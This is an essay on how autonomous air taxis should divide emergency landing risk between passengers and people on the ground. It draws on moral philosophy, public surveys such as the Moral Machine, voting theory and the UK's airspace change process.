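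How far in advance the designers judge also matters. Suppose a service makes a million flights a year over the same 2,000 residents, one of those flights ends in this emergency, and the people in the park and the boat are always some of those residents, each equally likely to be there. The yearly risks of death, in chances per million, are then as follows.

| | A: vertiport | B: park | C: river |
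|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger who flies 100 times a year | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Resident | 50 | 15 | 0.5 |

Whichever option is chosen, a passenger has the strongest objection if only the risk during the emergency counts. When risk is added up over the year, residents have the strongest objection to A and B, because they live below every flight while each passenger boards only a few. On the ex ante view, the system should now choose C.

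Frick offers some help in choosing between these moments. For an action with several stages, he asks whether the person acting could justify each stage given what she knows by then. A pilot who can see three people in the park has to justify landing there to those three. The test is harder to apply to software, because the engineers act months earlier, when nobody knows who will be in the park, and no person acts during the landing itself. The landing could be treated as a new act or as the last effect of what the engineers did. The yearly figures seem the better basis for writing the rule, since the rule will govern every flight and residents can still object to it, but they are much less comforting to someone who sees an aircraft coming down toward her.

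### Fair exchange, consent and benefit

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, starts from a right that both of these approaches leave out. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that everyone has a right, though not an absolute one, to be free from risks that other people impose. Enforcing this right strictly would make social life impossible, because nobody could even drive to work. Hansson therefore allows people to expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gets to use the roads in return.

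Ranking A, B and C by Hansson's criterion requires looking at the whole service as well as the figures. Residents who use air taxis, or who may one day need an air ambulance, get something in return for the flights overhead. A resident who never flies, and whose street lies under the only approach to the vertiport, bears the risk and gets nothing in return. A is the hardest option to defend to her until the operator improves her position, which it could do by alternating approach paths or paying the neighbourhood.

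Whether a resident gains an advantage depends on the alternative. A resident may be better off with air taxis than with no new transport but worse off than with a new tram line. An operator can also claim that almost anything benefits everyone by helping the local economy. The criterion works best where the exchange is specific enough for the resident to check.

Passengers have agreed to fly. They can read the safety record and stay at home, while residents can avoid the risk only by moving. HSE's risk limit for workers is ten times its limit for the public, which reflects this difference. If designers gave residents extra weight for this reason, the software in the opening example would choose the river only if a death on the ground counted more than about twice as much as a passenger's.

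But people can consent only to what they know about. Menon and Alexander think that in some fields, including road transport, developers should explain a system's ethical behaviour as part of its certification, because the people exposed to it are probably unaware of the principles it follows. Someone who buys an air-taxi ticket has not agreed to a rule that spares people on the ground by making her six times as likely to die, unless the operator has told her about it.

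Passengers can also benefit from a flight without having consented to it, as a child or an unconscious patient in an air ambulance does. If consent weakens a passenger's claim, theirs should be as strong as a resident's, but if benefit weakens it, the patient's may be the weakest of all, since the flight is saving his life. Both conclusions are uncomfortable, and software that treated passengers differently on such grounds would break the rules against weighing personal characteristics that already apply to cars.

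### A carrier's duty to its passengers

Passengers may be owed more protection because they have paid the operator to carry them safely and cannot steer. California's Civil Code requires anyone who carries people for reward to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety. Many other American states have a similar rule, although New York's highest court replaced its own in 1998 with a duty of ordinary reasonable care.

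But a duty to take great care of one person does not permit endangering another. A taxi driver taking a sick passenger to hospital may drive fast on an empty road but may not drive on the pavement. The UK's Civil Aviation Act 1982 also protects people on the ground, by normally making an aircraft's owner liable for injuries it causes them even if nobody was negligent.

A moderate duty to passengers would not change the result in the opening example. The software flies on to the vertiport only if a death on the ground counts for less than about 0.57 of a passenger's death, which would be a very strong preference for customers over strangers.

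In 2016 a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz told *Car and Driver* magazine that if only one person could be saved for certain, a car should save the one inside. After an outcry, the company said that neither programmers nor cars may weigh human lives. EU rules now forbid manufacturers from ranking the safety of people outside an automated vehicle below that of its occupants.

The conflict disappears when nobody is on board, as with the small drones that Safe2Ditch lands. According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), the delivery company Nuro has said that a vehicle without occupants can put people's safety before its contents in an unavoidable collision.

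### Whether trolley cases help

Philosophers have tested many of these principles on trolley cases. In Philippa Foot's original, from 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can let it kill five people or steer it onto a track where it will kill one. According to *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018), the versions for self-driving cars share three features: a collision is unavoidable, the vehicle can still choose who suffers it, and the outcomes are certain. Many engineers and some philosophers think designers can learn very little from such cases.

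Luuk van Dijk, the founder of Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control systems, told Flying magazine that no system should have to choose "who to kill" every time it lands. He thinks a machine can avoid most such choices by keeping a plan ready before anything goes wrong. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, made a similar point about cars in a published discussion, *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021). Kuipers thinks skilled driving consists of recognising the earlier moments when a driver can still avoid the dilemma, such as the turn into a narrow street, where learner drivers slow down in case something blocks it.

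This is good engineering advice, and it would prevent more deaths than any theory of dilemmas. But a plan made before an engine fails already ranks the possible landing sites. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, gave Flying magazine an example. A damaged aircraft can land in a car park beside a school, in a field of animals or on an empty road. Its software puts human life first, animal life second and property third, so it heads for the road. Fisher's ranking settles this case easily because the case doesn't require weighing one person's life against another's.

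Critics also say that trolley cases hardly ever happen. Samuel Schwartz, cited in the Freewheeling blog post *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, replies that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide by some estimates, so a dilemma that arose once in 12 billion miles would still arise about 1,000 times a year. Himmelreich criticizes trolley cases but does not accept the rarity argument, because programmers must give the car some response to such a situation, even if it never occurs.

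His own objection is that two of the assumptions conflict. If a car's systems have failed badly enough to make a crash unavoidable, they may also be unable to choose its target. If a pedestrian steps in front of a working car at low speed, the car has time to choose, but its passenger would survive hitting a wall, so the choice is between the pedestrian's death and the passenger's injury. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car probably has no time to choose.

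This objection applies less to aircraft than to cars. Van Dijk thinks dilemmas arise less naturally in the air, where there is usually room to avoid things, and he is surely right while the engines are running. An aircraft without thrust has to come down, but it may glide for minutes under full control. The airline crew who ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 had about three and a half minutes between hitting a flock of birds and reaching the water. Many air taxis will glide badly, if at all, so there will be less time to make the choice, but it will still have to be made.

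The least realistic assumption in trolley cases is that outcomes are certain. Real emergencies involve probabilities, and Himmelreich quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's verdict that no principle drawn from decades of trolley cases can handle ordinary risk. Geoff Keeling replies in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) that the cases are deliberately simple, because holding everything else fixed shows which considerations matter morally, such as how many people are at risk or who created the danger. Designers can then apply those considerations to choices that involve probabilities.

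Each of them is partly right. The question of whether residents have a stronger claim than passengers is clearer when the deaths are certain, and a designer also has to answer it when they are uncertain. But a principle that works for certain deaths may not work for risks. "Never kill a bystander to save a passenger" is a plausible rule for a trolley case, but "never raise a bystander's risk to lower a passenger's" would keep an air taxi from making even a small detour over houses to avoid a storm. The trolley case suggests which considerations should count, but not how much weight each should get.

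Critics also object that trolley cases assume a programmer who writes explicit principles, whereas many modern systems learn their behaviour from examples. Developers still choose the examples and decide which results to reward, so they make the same judgements less visibly. Early air taxis may not raise this issue. Jonathan Lovegren of Wisk Aero told Flying that his company's aircraft would follow fixed rules, much like an airliner's autopilot, with a person on the ground directing where they go.

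Cars can avoid many dilemmas by braking. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that braking should be the default in any imminent crash, because swerving adds dangers that the software can't predict. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he writes as a doctoral student. A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems already favors braking. It lets a car swerve only if doing so is at least as safe for everyone as braking, hits nobody else, and doesn't force another driver into braking they can't manage. Aircraft have no equivalent of stopping in their lane. Holding course may be the most predictable thing an air taxi can do, but it must still land somewhere.

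Himmelreich's last objection to trolley cases is that they ask what one person should do, when a whole society has to live with the answer and its members disagree. The objection also applies beyond trolley cases. Moral argument remains useful, because people who have to agree on a rule need reasons to offer one another. But an argument that convinces its author does not entitle that author to decide for everyone else.

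### Experts and manufacturers

*What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) suggests that future engineers should ask what gives them the authority to distribute risk through their algorithms. The usual answer is their knowledge, which is also the argument for letting experts set the costs in ACAS X. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) adds that members of a profession may share enough beliefs to settle disputes with reasons they all accept. This helps explain how the committees behind ACAS X could agree.

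Residents are not members of that profession, and their disagreement with passengers is not about engineering. Yi's article for the World Economic Forum distinguishes a machine's ability to make a decision from the right to make it, and the same distinction applies to experts. Even commercial aviation's safety record, which experts could fairly claim as their own, owes something to politics. *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Conner, 2026) attributes the gap between almost no deaths in American passenger aviation and about 40,000 a year on the roads to what leaders have decided is "safe enough".

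Manufacturers have the same knowledge and a stronger conflict of interest. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, warns in work with colleagues that managing a company's financial risk is different from keeping people safe. These goals conflict when a safer design costs more than settling the expected lawsuits, as critics said of the Ford Pinto's fuel tank.

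Liability law can also influence the choice between victims. Himmelreich notes that American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants lose, which gives manufacturers a reason to treat people differently according to what they earn. Suppose an air taxi can land in a rich district, with 0.03 expected deaths and damages of $2 million per death, or in a poor one, with 0.10 expected deaths and damages of $500,000 per death. Expected damages are $60,000 in the rich district and $50,000 in the poor one, so a manufacturer that minimised its costs would choose the poor district, with more than three times as many expected deaths.

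Companies may also want to put a system into service before it is as safe as a human operator, on the grounds that it will learn and save more lives later. Many people may benefit in the future, but most of them will not be the people who bear the early risk. William Widen, a law professor in the same discussion, compares early deployment to using people on the roads as guinea pigs. He criticised the self-driving company Aurora for a share-listing document that did not say what standard its vehicles would have to meet before entering service. Menon and Alexander would allow a temporary rise in risk only as an adjustment to some fairer method, and only with an explicit justification in the safety case.

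### A setting for each passenger

If manufacturers shouldn't decide, perhaps users should. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose giving self-driving cars a knob that the owner or passenger can set to egoism (favouring the people inside), altruism (favouring those outside) or an impartial position in between. Manufacturers would only have to make sure that the car follows the setting. The proposal allows for differences of conscience, and it places the moral burden of the choice on someone who at least knows she has made it.

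In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Gogoll and Müller argue against letting people choose their own car's ethics setting because it would leave everyone worse off. They describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever others do, although all would do better if nobody did.

In a hypothetical case, Ana and Ben each own a self-driving car and are equally likely to meet the other's car in an emergency. With an impartial setting, a car exposes its owner and the other person to a yearly risk of 2 in a million each. A selfish setting cuts the owner's risk to 1 in a million but raises the other person's to 5 in a million. Ana's total risk comes from both her own car and Ben's.

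| Ana's yearly risk, per million | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car is impartial | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Ana's car is selfish | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana lowers her risk by 1 in a million if she chooses the selfish setting for her car. Ben reasons the same way, so both end up with a risk of 6 in a million when they could have had 4. Neither gains by switching alone, because that would raise their own risk to 7. A law requiring the impartial setting would help them both, and each could vote for it out of pure self-interest. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose a single setting that minimises harm to everyone affected.

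The dilemma is a strong reason to have a shared rule, but a weaker reason to have the particular rule the argument concludes with. Any common rule that left Ana and Ben with a risk below 6, including one that favoured occupants a little, would be better for both than mutual selfishness.

The prisoner's dilemma argument also depends on people changing places, as Ana does when she is sometimes in the car that chooses and sometimes in the path of one. Suppose that air taxis had the same figures, and every aircraft changed from impartial to selfish. The risk to someone who flew often and lived far from any flight path would fall by 1 in a million, while the risk to a resident who never flew would rise by 3 in a million. They are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the selfish rule is better for the frequent flyer. A mandatory setting may still be right, but the case for it has to rest on fairness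 to the resident.

A knob would work poorly in an air taxi because four strangers may share the cabin and disagree about where to set it, and a regulator would have to approve every setting. It is easier to let passengers make choices that affect only the people on board, such as whether to accept a longer flight for a smoother ride.

### Authority under disagreement

Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, looks for legitimate authority in political institutions. He starts with a choice that arises far more often than a crash, whether to turn across oncoming traffic or go round the block. The turn is one of the more dangerous ordinary manoeuvres, but the extra risk is negligible for one driver. A company that programs a whole fleet decides for every car at every junction, so a small change in how much risk the cars take when turning may injure many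 people over a year.

Himmelreich thinks neither philosophers nor surveys can settle such a trade-off alone. Nobody knows which moral theory is correct, and people should have some freedom to act on their own view even if it is mistaken. Surveys can measure disagreement, but how to resolve it is another moral question. Surveys can also pick up prejudice, such as that of drivers who yield less readily to pedestrians of a particular race.

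Himmelreich argues that political philosophy adds concerns that both methods neglect. Reasonable people disagree because the evidence is complicated and their lives have been different. Individuals should keep control over some of their own choices. And even a right decision can come from a body with no authority to make it. A private company would have no authority to ban meat, for example, even if everyone agreed that eating it was wrong. Himmelreich therefore wants companies to democratise decisions that affect people's safety, through government regulation, participation by those affected or public deliberation. He would also let passengers set some of a car's driving parameters, though his concern for other people's interests suggests limits on which ones.

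Some political philosophers set a more demanding test, under which authorities must justify their decisions with public reasons, which no reasonable person would reject. Reuben Binns has proposed this standard for automated decisions. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* argues that it is too demanding for them. John Rawls, who developed the idea, required public reasons only for fundamental political questions, while designing an automated system involves many smaller questions on which reasonable people differ. For example, nobody could show that people could reasonably object to a weight of 1.2 for people on the ground but not to a weight of 1.5.

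If people can't settle on a number by reasoning alone, they need a procedure whose result they can accept even when they disagree with it. A majority vote, the obvious candidate, is risky for residents. In a city of a million people, the 2,000 who live under the approach to a vertiport would lose every vote in which the rest wanted cheaper flights. Himmelreich is also wary of treating majority opinion as a reason to compel everyone. Residents would be safer with a limit on individual risk, like HSE's upper limit, that no majority could raise for convenience.

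Public institutions are slow and could not sensibly approve every number in a flight computer. They could set the order of priorities, the limits and a range for the most contested weights, and leave the rest to engineers. In the opening example, the air taxi would land in the park whatever weight the engineers chose from a range of 0.8 to 1.5. If different weights within the range led to different choices in a test emergency, the engineers would have to report the case to the body that set the range, which would then decide.

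## What people say they prefer, and how preferences can be combined

A public body setting a range for a contested weight could start by asking people what they want. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about cars, in which people's answers depend on whether they are judging a rule, buying a car or supporting a law.

### Approving of a rule and buying the car

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports the best-known surveys. The six online surveys had 1,928 participants in the United States, who were paid 25 cents each and were not necessarily representative of the country.

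In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either hit ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. Most of them (76%) thought swerving was more moral. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, of 451 people, approval of sacrificing the passenger depended on how many pedestrians it would save. Only 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian.

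These answers give a rough range for w, the weight of a death outside the vehicle relative to a passenger's. Assuming that swerving is no worse in itself than staying on course, the typical participant's w was above 0.1, because ten pedestrians outweighed one passenger, but no higher than about 1. That range is too wide to decide the air-taxi example, where the choice between the vertiport and the park changes at w = 0.57.

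The participants were less keen to buy the kind of car they approved of. In the third survey, 259 people imagined travelling with someone else, in some cases a family member, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to save more people. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a rule for other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

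Participants also did not want a law requiring self-sacrifice. The 376 people in the fifth survey gave self-sacrifice a median moral rating of 70 out of 100, but average support for enforcing it stayed below 50 in every scenario. In the sixth survey, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Gogoll and Müller argued for a mandatory setting on the assumption that even selfish people would vote for it, but most of these participants would not have.

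Bonnefon and colleagues worried that such a law could increase deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, and replacing all of them would cut this to 200 with cars that protect their passengers or 190 with cars that minimise deaths. If half of drivers switch to passenger-protecting cars, 600 people die. If the law allows only cars that minimise deaths and a fifth of drivers switch, 838 die. The law would save lives only if more than about 49% of drivers still switched. But stated intentions to buy are weak evidence about sales, especially for a product nobody could buy in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that attitudes might change.

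*Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim that found the same gap. Participants rated algorithms that save the most lives as more ethical and better for society, but did not prefer them as strongly for themselves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) repeats the first of the 2015 surveys with language models instead of people, so it can't show whether public opinion has changed.

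### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind is Awad, Dsouza and colleagues' *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Their website, which opened in June 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in up to nine respects, including number, age, sex, social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Millions of people made 39.61 million decisions.

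Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference in probability. For age it was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

They then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

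- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, where the preference for the young was much weaker.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, where people favoured the young, women and high-status characters more strongly.

People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers, which matters most for air taxis, was about the same in all three regional clusters.

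The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. The scenarios also left out uncertainty about whether people would die and about who was a child or a doctor. The Moral Machine therefore did not measure what people think of the constant small shifts in risk that Azim Shariff, who worked on both studies, described to Inside Science.

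### How the question changes the answer

The Moral Machine did not give visitors the option of treating people equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave that option to some of their 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could also choose equal treatment did so.

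Awad and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the wording had favored the equal-treatment option. The first two options described killing one group to save another, while the third mentioned only treating lives "equally". An equally accurate wording would have been that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

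The reply also reports unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who set a slider for each preference after making their choices. Most still favoured the young. Their choices had also favoured high-status characters, but the most common slider position for social status was equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices revealed a bias these people would not want a car to act on. Preference elicitation based on those choices would have copied the bias into the software.

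The two teams' results are close on how to weigh passengers against pedestrians. Equal treatment was the most common answer both to Bigman and Gray's question and on the sliders, which would put w at about 1. This preference may not carry over to air taxis, because many residents will never board one.

### Surveys about aircraft

The European aviation regulator EASA commissioned the consultancy McKinsey to survey 3,690 people in and around Barcelona, Budapest, Hamburg, Milan, Paris and the Danish-Swedish Öresund region in early 2021. EASA's *Urban Air Mobility Survey Evaluation Report* found that 83% had a positive view of air taxis and delivery drones in general. Support for air taxis depended much more on whether the aircraft had a pilot than on whether people imagined themselves as passengers or as people on the ground.

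| | Pilot on board | No pilot on board |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in trying an air taxi | 75% | 43% |
| As a pedestrian, would accept air taxis overhead | 70% | 44% |

These figures don't give a value for w, because someone can accept both roles without saying how much passenger safety she would give up to protect people below. The same respondents also answered for both roles. The 29% who were unlikely to use either air taxis or drones most closely resemble residents who would bear the risk and benefit little, and their views may differ from the average.

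*What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) separates the roles better by randomly assigning each participant to be either a passenger on a self-driving cart in a shopping mall or airport, or a pedestrian near it, and then asking how safe the cart's behaviour felt. A similar survey about air taxis could ask people in each role to choose between the vertiport, the park and the river. Anyone who preferred the park to both alternatives would have a w between about 0.57 and 2.07.

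EASA has also surveyed 231 aviation professionals, about 80% of them male and most with more than ten years' experience. David Waller, its representative in Southeast Asia, presented the results in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* at an ICAO workshop in November 2025. Respondents rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of AI in eight situations, such as software that monitors a pilot's physical condition or advises on whether to abandon a landing. Their ratings averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Between 80.5% and 98.3% wanted regulation, depending on the situation, and the figure was highest where people work in teams with AI.

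The professionals also gave 2,395 reasons for not accepting AI. About 30% of these concerned the system itself and 28% its effects on the people using it, such as lost skills, while only 6% concerned aviation safety. Regulators can use these results to decide how crews should work with AI. But none of the eight situations involved dividing risk between passengers and residents, and the sample included only professionals, not the public.

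### Unfamiliar odds and other people's lives

Few people have a feel for the difference between a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-ten-million risk. In the drone part of EASA's 2021 survey, respondents chose between future scenarios that differed in noise, the number of drones in sight, and how likely a drone was to hit a pedestrian compared with how likely a car was to do so. The analysts worked out from these choices how much people valued each level of safety.

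| Chance that a drone hits a pedestrian, compared with a car | Value to respondents |
|---|---|
| Five times as high | −2.31 |
| The same | −0.06 |
| One-tenth | 0.86 |
| One-hundredth | 1.51 |

The last improvement removes about 1/44 as much risk as the first, but respondents valued it more than a quarter as highly (0.65 against 2.25). They seem to have responded to the steps on the scale more than to the number of people a drone would hit. If a regulator copied these values into the software's objective, the software would give about 13 times as much weight to removing a given amount of risk in the last step as in the first.

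Clearer descriptions, such as the expected deaths per decade in a named city, might reduce this problem. But approval of a rule would still not amount to a right to impose it. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' fifth survey seem to have seen this difference, since they rated self-sacrifice as moral but opposed making it law.

### Averaging three weights

Even if surveys measured everyone's weights perfectly, someone would still have to combine them. Suppose that in the air-taxi example the members of each group agree with one another, and that the passengers set w at 0.3, the regulator at 1 and the people below at 5. Using the same scoring method as before, where lower is better, the options score as follows.

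| | A: vertiport | B: park | C: river | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers (w = 0.3) | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.120 | A, B, C |
| Regulator (w = 1) | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.121 | B, A, C |
| People below (w = 5) | 0.520 | 0.210 | 0.125 | C, B, A |

The average of the three weights is 2.1, just above the 2.07 at which the river becomes better than the park, so the air taxi would ditch. But the groups could equally have stated how much a passenger's death counts relative to a death on the ground. The same opinions would then be 3.33, 1 and 0.2, which average 1.51. That corresponds to a w of about 0.66, so inverting the ratio would make the taxi land in the park instead.

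Averaging also gives each group a reason to exaggerate. If the passengers claimed a weight of 0, they would lower the average of w to 2.0 and move the landing from the river to the park. The people below could respond by claiming 50. The median, or middle value, avoids both problems here. It is 1 whichever way the groups write the ratio, and neither side can move it by making a more extreme claim.

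### Voting on the three options

The groups could vote on the landing site instead. If each group casts one vote for its first choice, the result is a three-way tie. If the groups compare the options in pairs, the park wins. The regulator and the people below prefer it to the vertiport, and the passengers and the regulator prefer it to the river. The regulator decides the outcome because its weight is between those of the other two groups. If it had chosen a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, it would have sided with the passengers and the vertiport would have won.

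With one vote per person, the 2,000 people below outvote the four passengers and the regulator, and the taxi goes to the river. But other passengers who use the route also have an interest in the rule. If 10,000 people use it in a year and all of them vote, they outnumber the residents and the taxi goes to the vertiport. Each option wins one of the three votes, even though the preferences are the same in all of them.

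Giving each group a single vote protects a small group from a large one, but someone has to define the groups. If residents and park users counted as separate groups, each with a weight of 5, the park and the river would tie 2–2.

### Arrow's theorem

The park's victory in the pairwise vote also depends on everyone ranking the options by a single weight. Suppose the people below first reject any option that exposes someone on the ground to more than a 1-in-500 risk, which rules out the park, and then prefer fewer deaths on the ground. Their order is now river, vertiport, park. Suppose also that the regulator's weight is 1.5, so its order is park, river, vertiport. The passengers' order is still vertiport, park, river.

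Two of the three groups now prefer the vertiport to the park, two prefer the park to the river, and two prefer the river to the vertiport. These majority preferences form a cycle, although each group's own ranking is consistent. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. If the first vote is between the vertiport and the park, the vertiport wins and then loses to the river, but if the first vote is between the park and the river, the park wins and then loses to the vertiport.

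The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that the group's order for any two options depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that a method can meet all these conditions only if one person's preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

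This does not make every vote arbitrary. If everyone ranks the landing sites by a single weight, as in the first version of the example, majority preferences can't form a cycle. A method can also use information about how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out, but it then needs a way to compare strength of feeling between people.

The condition about third options matters in an emergency because the list of feasible landing sites keeps changing. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with five options and a points system called the Borda count, in which a voter's last choice gets no points, the next-to-last gets one, and so on. Half the voters rank the options x, u, v, y, w from best to worst, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins with an average of 3 points to y's 2.5. If u and v are removed,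 y wins by 1.5 points to 1. An aircraft using this method could turn towards one runway, then turn back towards another because two runways it was never going to use had become unavailable.

### A voting system built on the Moral Machine

Noothigattu and colleagues designed a system for self-driving cars that avoids such reversals. They intended it only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not dictate an answer. It works in four steps.

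First, people compare pairs of outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, about 14 each. The system describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the people are passengers, and infers how much weight each person gives each feature, using nearly the same formula as Lepird's method for experts. It then averages everyone's weights into one set. In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with these weights and picks the best. This takes almost no time, whereas evaluating a separate model for each of the 1.3 million people would take far too long. Dropping a losing option can't change the winner, because each option's score depends only on its own features.

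Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, once the weights are averaged, any voting rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally and never penalises an option for gaining support would accept the same winner. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged weights gave the same outcome as a Borda count of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

Those figures measure how little the averaging distorts the models, not how well the models match people's views. In simulations with invented voters, whose true weights were known, the inferred weights gave the right group decision 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per person. The real visitors made only about half as many comparisons. This method also gives larger weights to someone who always gives the same kind of answer than to someone who wavers, so the consistent person pulls the average further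 even if the waverer cares just as much.

The system also uses the Moral Machine's features, which include sex, age and profession but not probabilities or degrees of injury. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Designers could remove the features that German and EU rules forbid, but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that omitting a feature is itself an ethical choice, and one that does not come from the data. It also objects that Noothigattu and colleagues call the system's decisions "credible" without establishing that they are ethical. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Awad had called the Moral Machine's purpose purely descriptive, while the voting system uses the same data to automate decisions.

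There is a good practical case for using the system as a fallback, since the car must do something and averaging many opinions may cancel out individual mistakes. But averaging can't correct for who took part. Among the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. In a single worldwide average, the country with the most respondents would count for more than 4,000 times as much as the country with the fewest, regardless of which one the car was driving in.

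## How passengers and people below flight paths can take part

A survey records what people prefer but gives them no say over what a regulator or manufacturer does with the answers. An authority can also inform people about its decision, consult them before making it, give them seats on the body that makes it, or let them veto it. For an air taxi, the regulator could inform the residents below by publishing the software's emergency priorities. It could consult them by inviting comments on a draft, though it could reject every comment. If a resident had a seat on the deciding committee, the other members could still outvote her, whereas a veto would let residents stop a rule by themselves.

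In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of participation as rungs of a ladder. She classed informing and consulting as tokenism, because people could speak without any assurance that officials would act. This undervalues consultation in one respect, since a comment can reveal a fact that engineers missed, such as a nursery school beside a landing site. Her criticism is fairer when the dispute is about who should bear a risk. Calling all these forms "participation" obscures the differences between them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that AI designers use the term for widely different practices, with no shared set of principles.

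### What each group can use now

Passengers can refuse to buy a ticket, complain, or join an association. Refusing to fly is powerful if many people do it, but passengers can react only to what they know about, such as the price or a recent accident. An association can press a regulator directly. The American group FlyersRights petitioned the FAA to set minimum seat sizes, partly because cramped rows might slow an evacuation. The FAA refused, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ordered it to reconsider because the agency had relied on undisclosed tests. The FAA refused again the following year, so the association had obtained a better explanation but no part in the decision.

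People on the ground have more formal ways to take part. In the UK, they can object to planning applications for vertiports and to proposed flight paths. In the United States, they can comment on environmental reviews. In both countries, they can ask a court to check whether the authority followed the law. These procedures mostly let people give their views without the power to block a decision. Local consent for driverless taxi services in the UK is closer to a veto, but the council decides whether to give it, and its decision covers the service as a whole.

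### Flight paths in the UK

A new version of the UK's airspace change process took effect on 1 October 2026. An airport or air traffic control provider usually proposes a change, according to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) page *What is an airspace change proposal?* A sponsor, which may be the same organisation, designs the change, identifies the people it may affect and consults them. The CAA then decides whether to approve it, unless the transport secretary takes over the decision.

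The latest large consultation covered Scotland. Edinburgh and Glasgow airports and NATS, the air traffic company, proposed new routes and took comments for 14 weeks. NATS's *Consultation to modernise Scotland's skies draws to a close* (2026) reports more than 2,500 responses from the public and the industry, and more than 1,500 people at meetings and online sessions. People could study noise maps and hear how an aircraft might sound at a place they chose. By February 2026 the airports and NATS had only begun sorting the responses by whether they might alter the design, and had not yet changed the routes.

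The organisation that wants the change is therefore the first to select among the objections. It has also been responsible for moderating responses since January 2024, according to the CAA's *Review of CAP 1616 Airspace Change process*. The CAA reviews the consultation afterwards, which limits the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

The number of flights is not open to change at this stage. Under the Department for Transport's *Air Navigation Guidance 2026*, planning decisions settle how many flights an airport may have, and the airspace process may not revisit them. Anyone who objects to the number of flights has to do so during planning. The guidance also puts the aims of airspace design in strict priority:

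1. Make the design safe and workable.
2. Enable the flights that planning decisions permit.
3. Minimise change to the areas that already experience noise from aircraft below 5,000 feet.
4. Minimise the total harm from noise below 5,000 feet.
5. At and above 5,000 feet, let aircraft fly efficiently.

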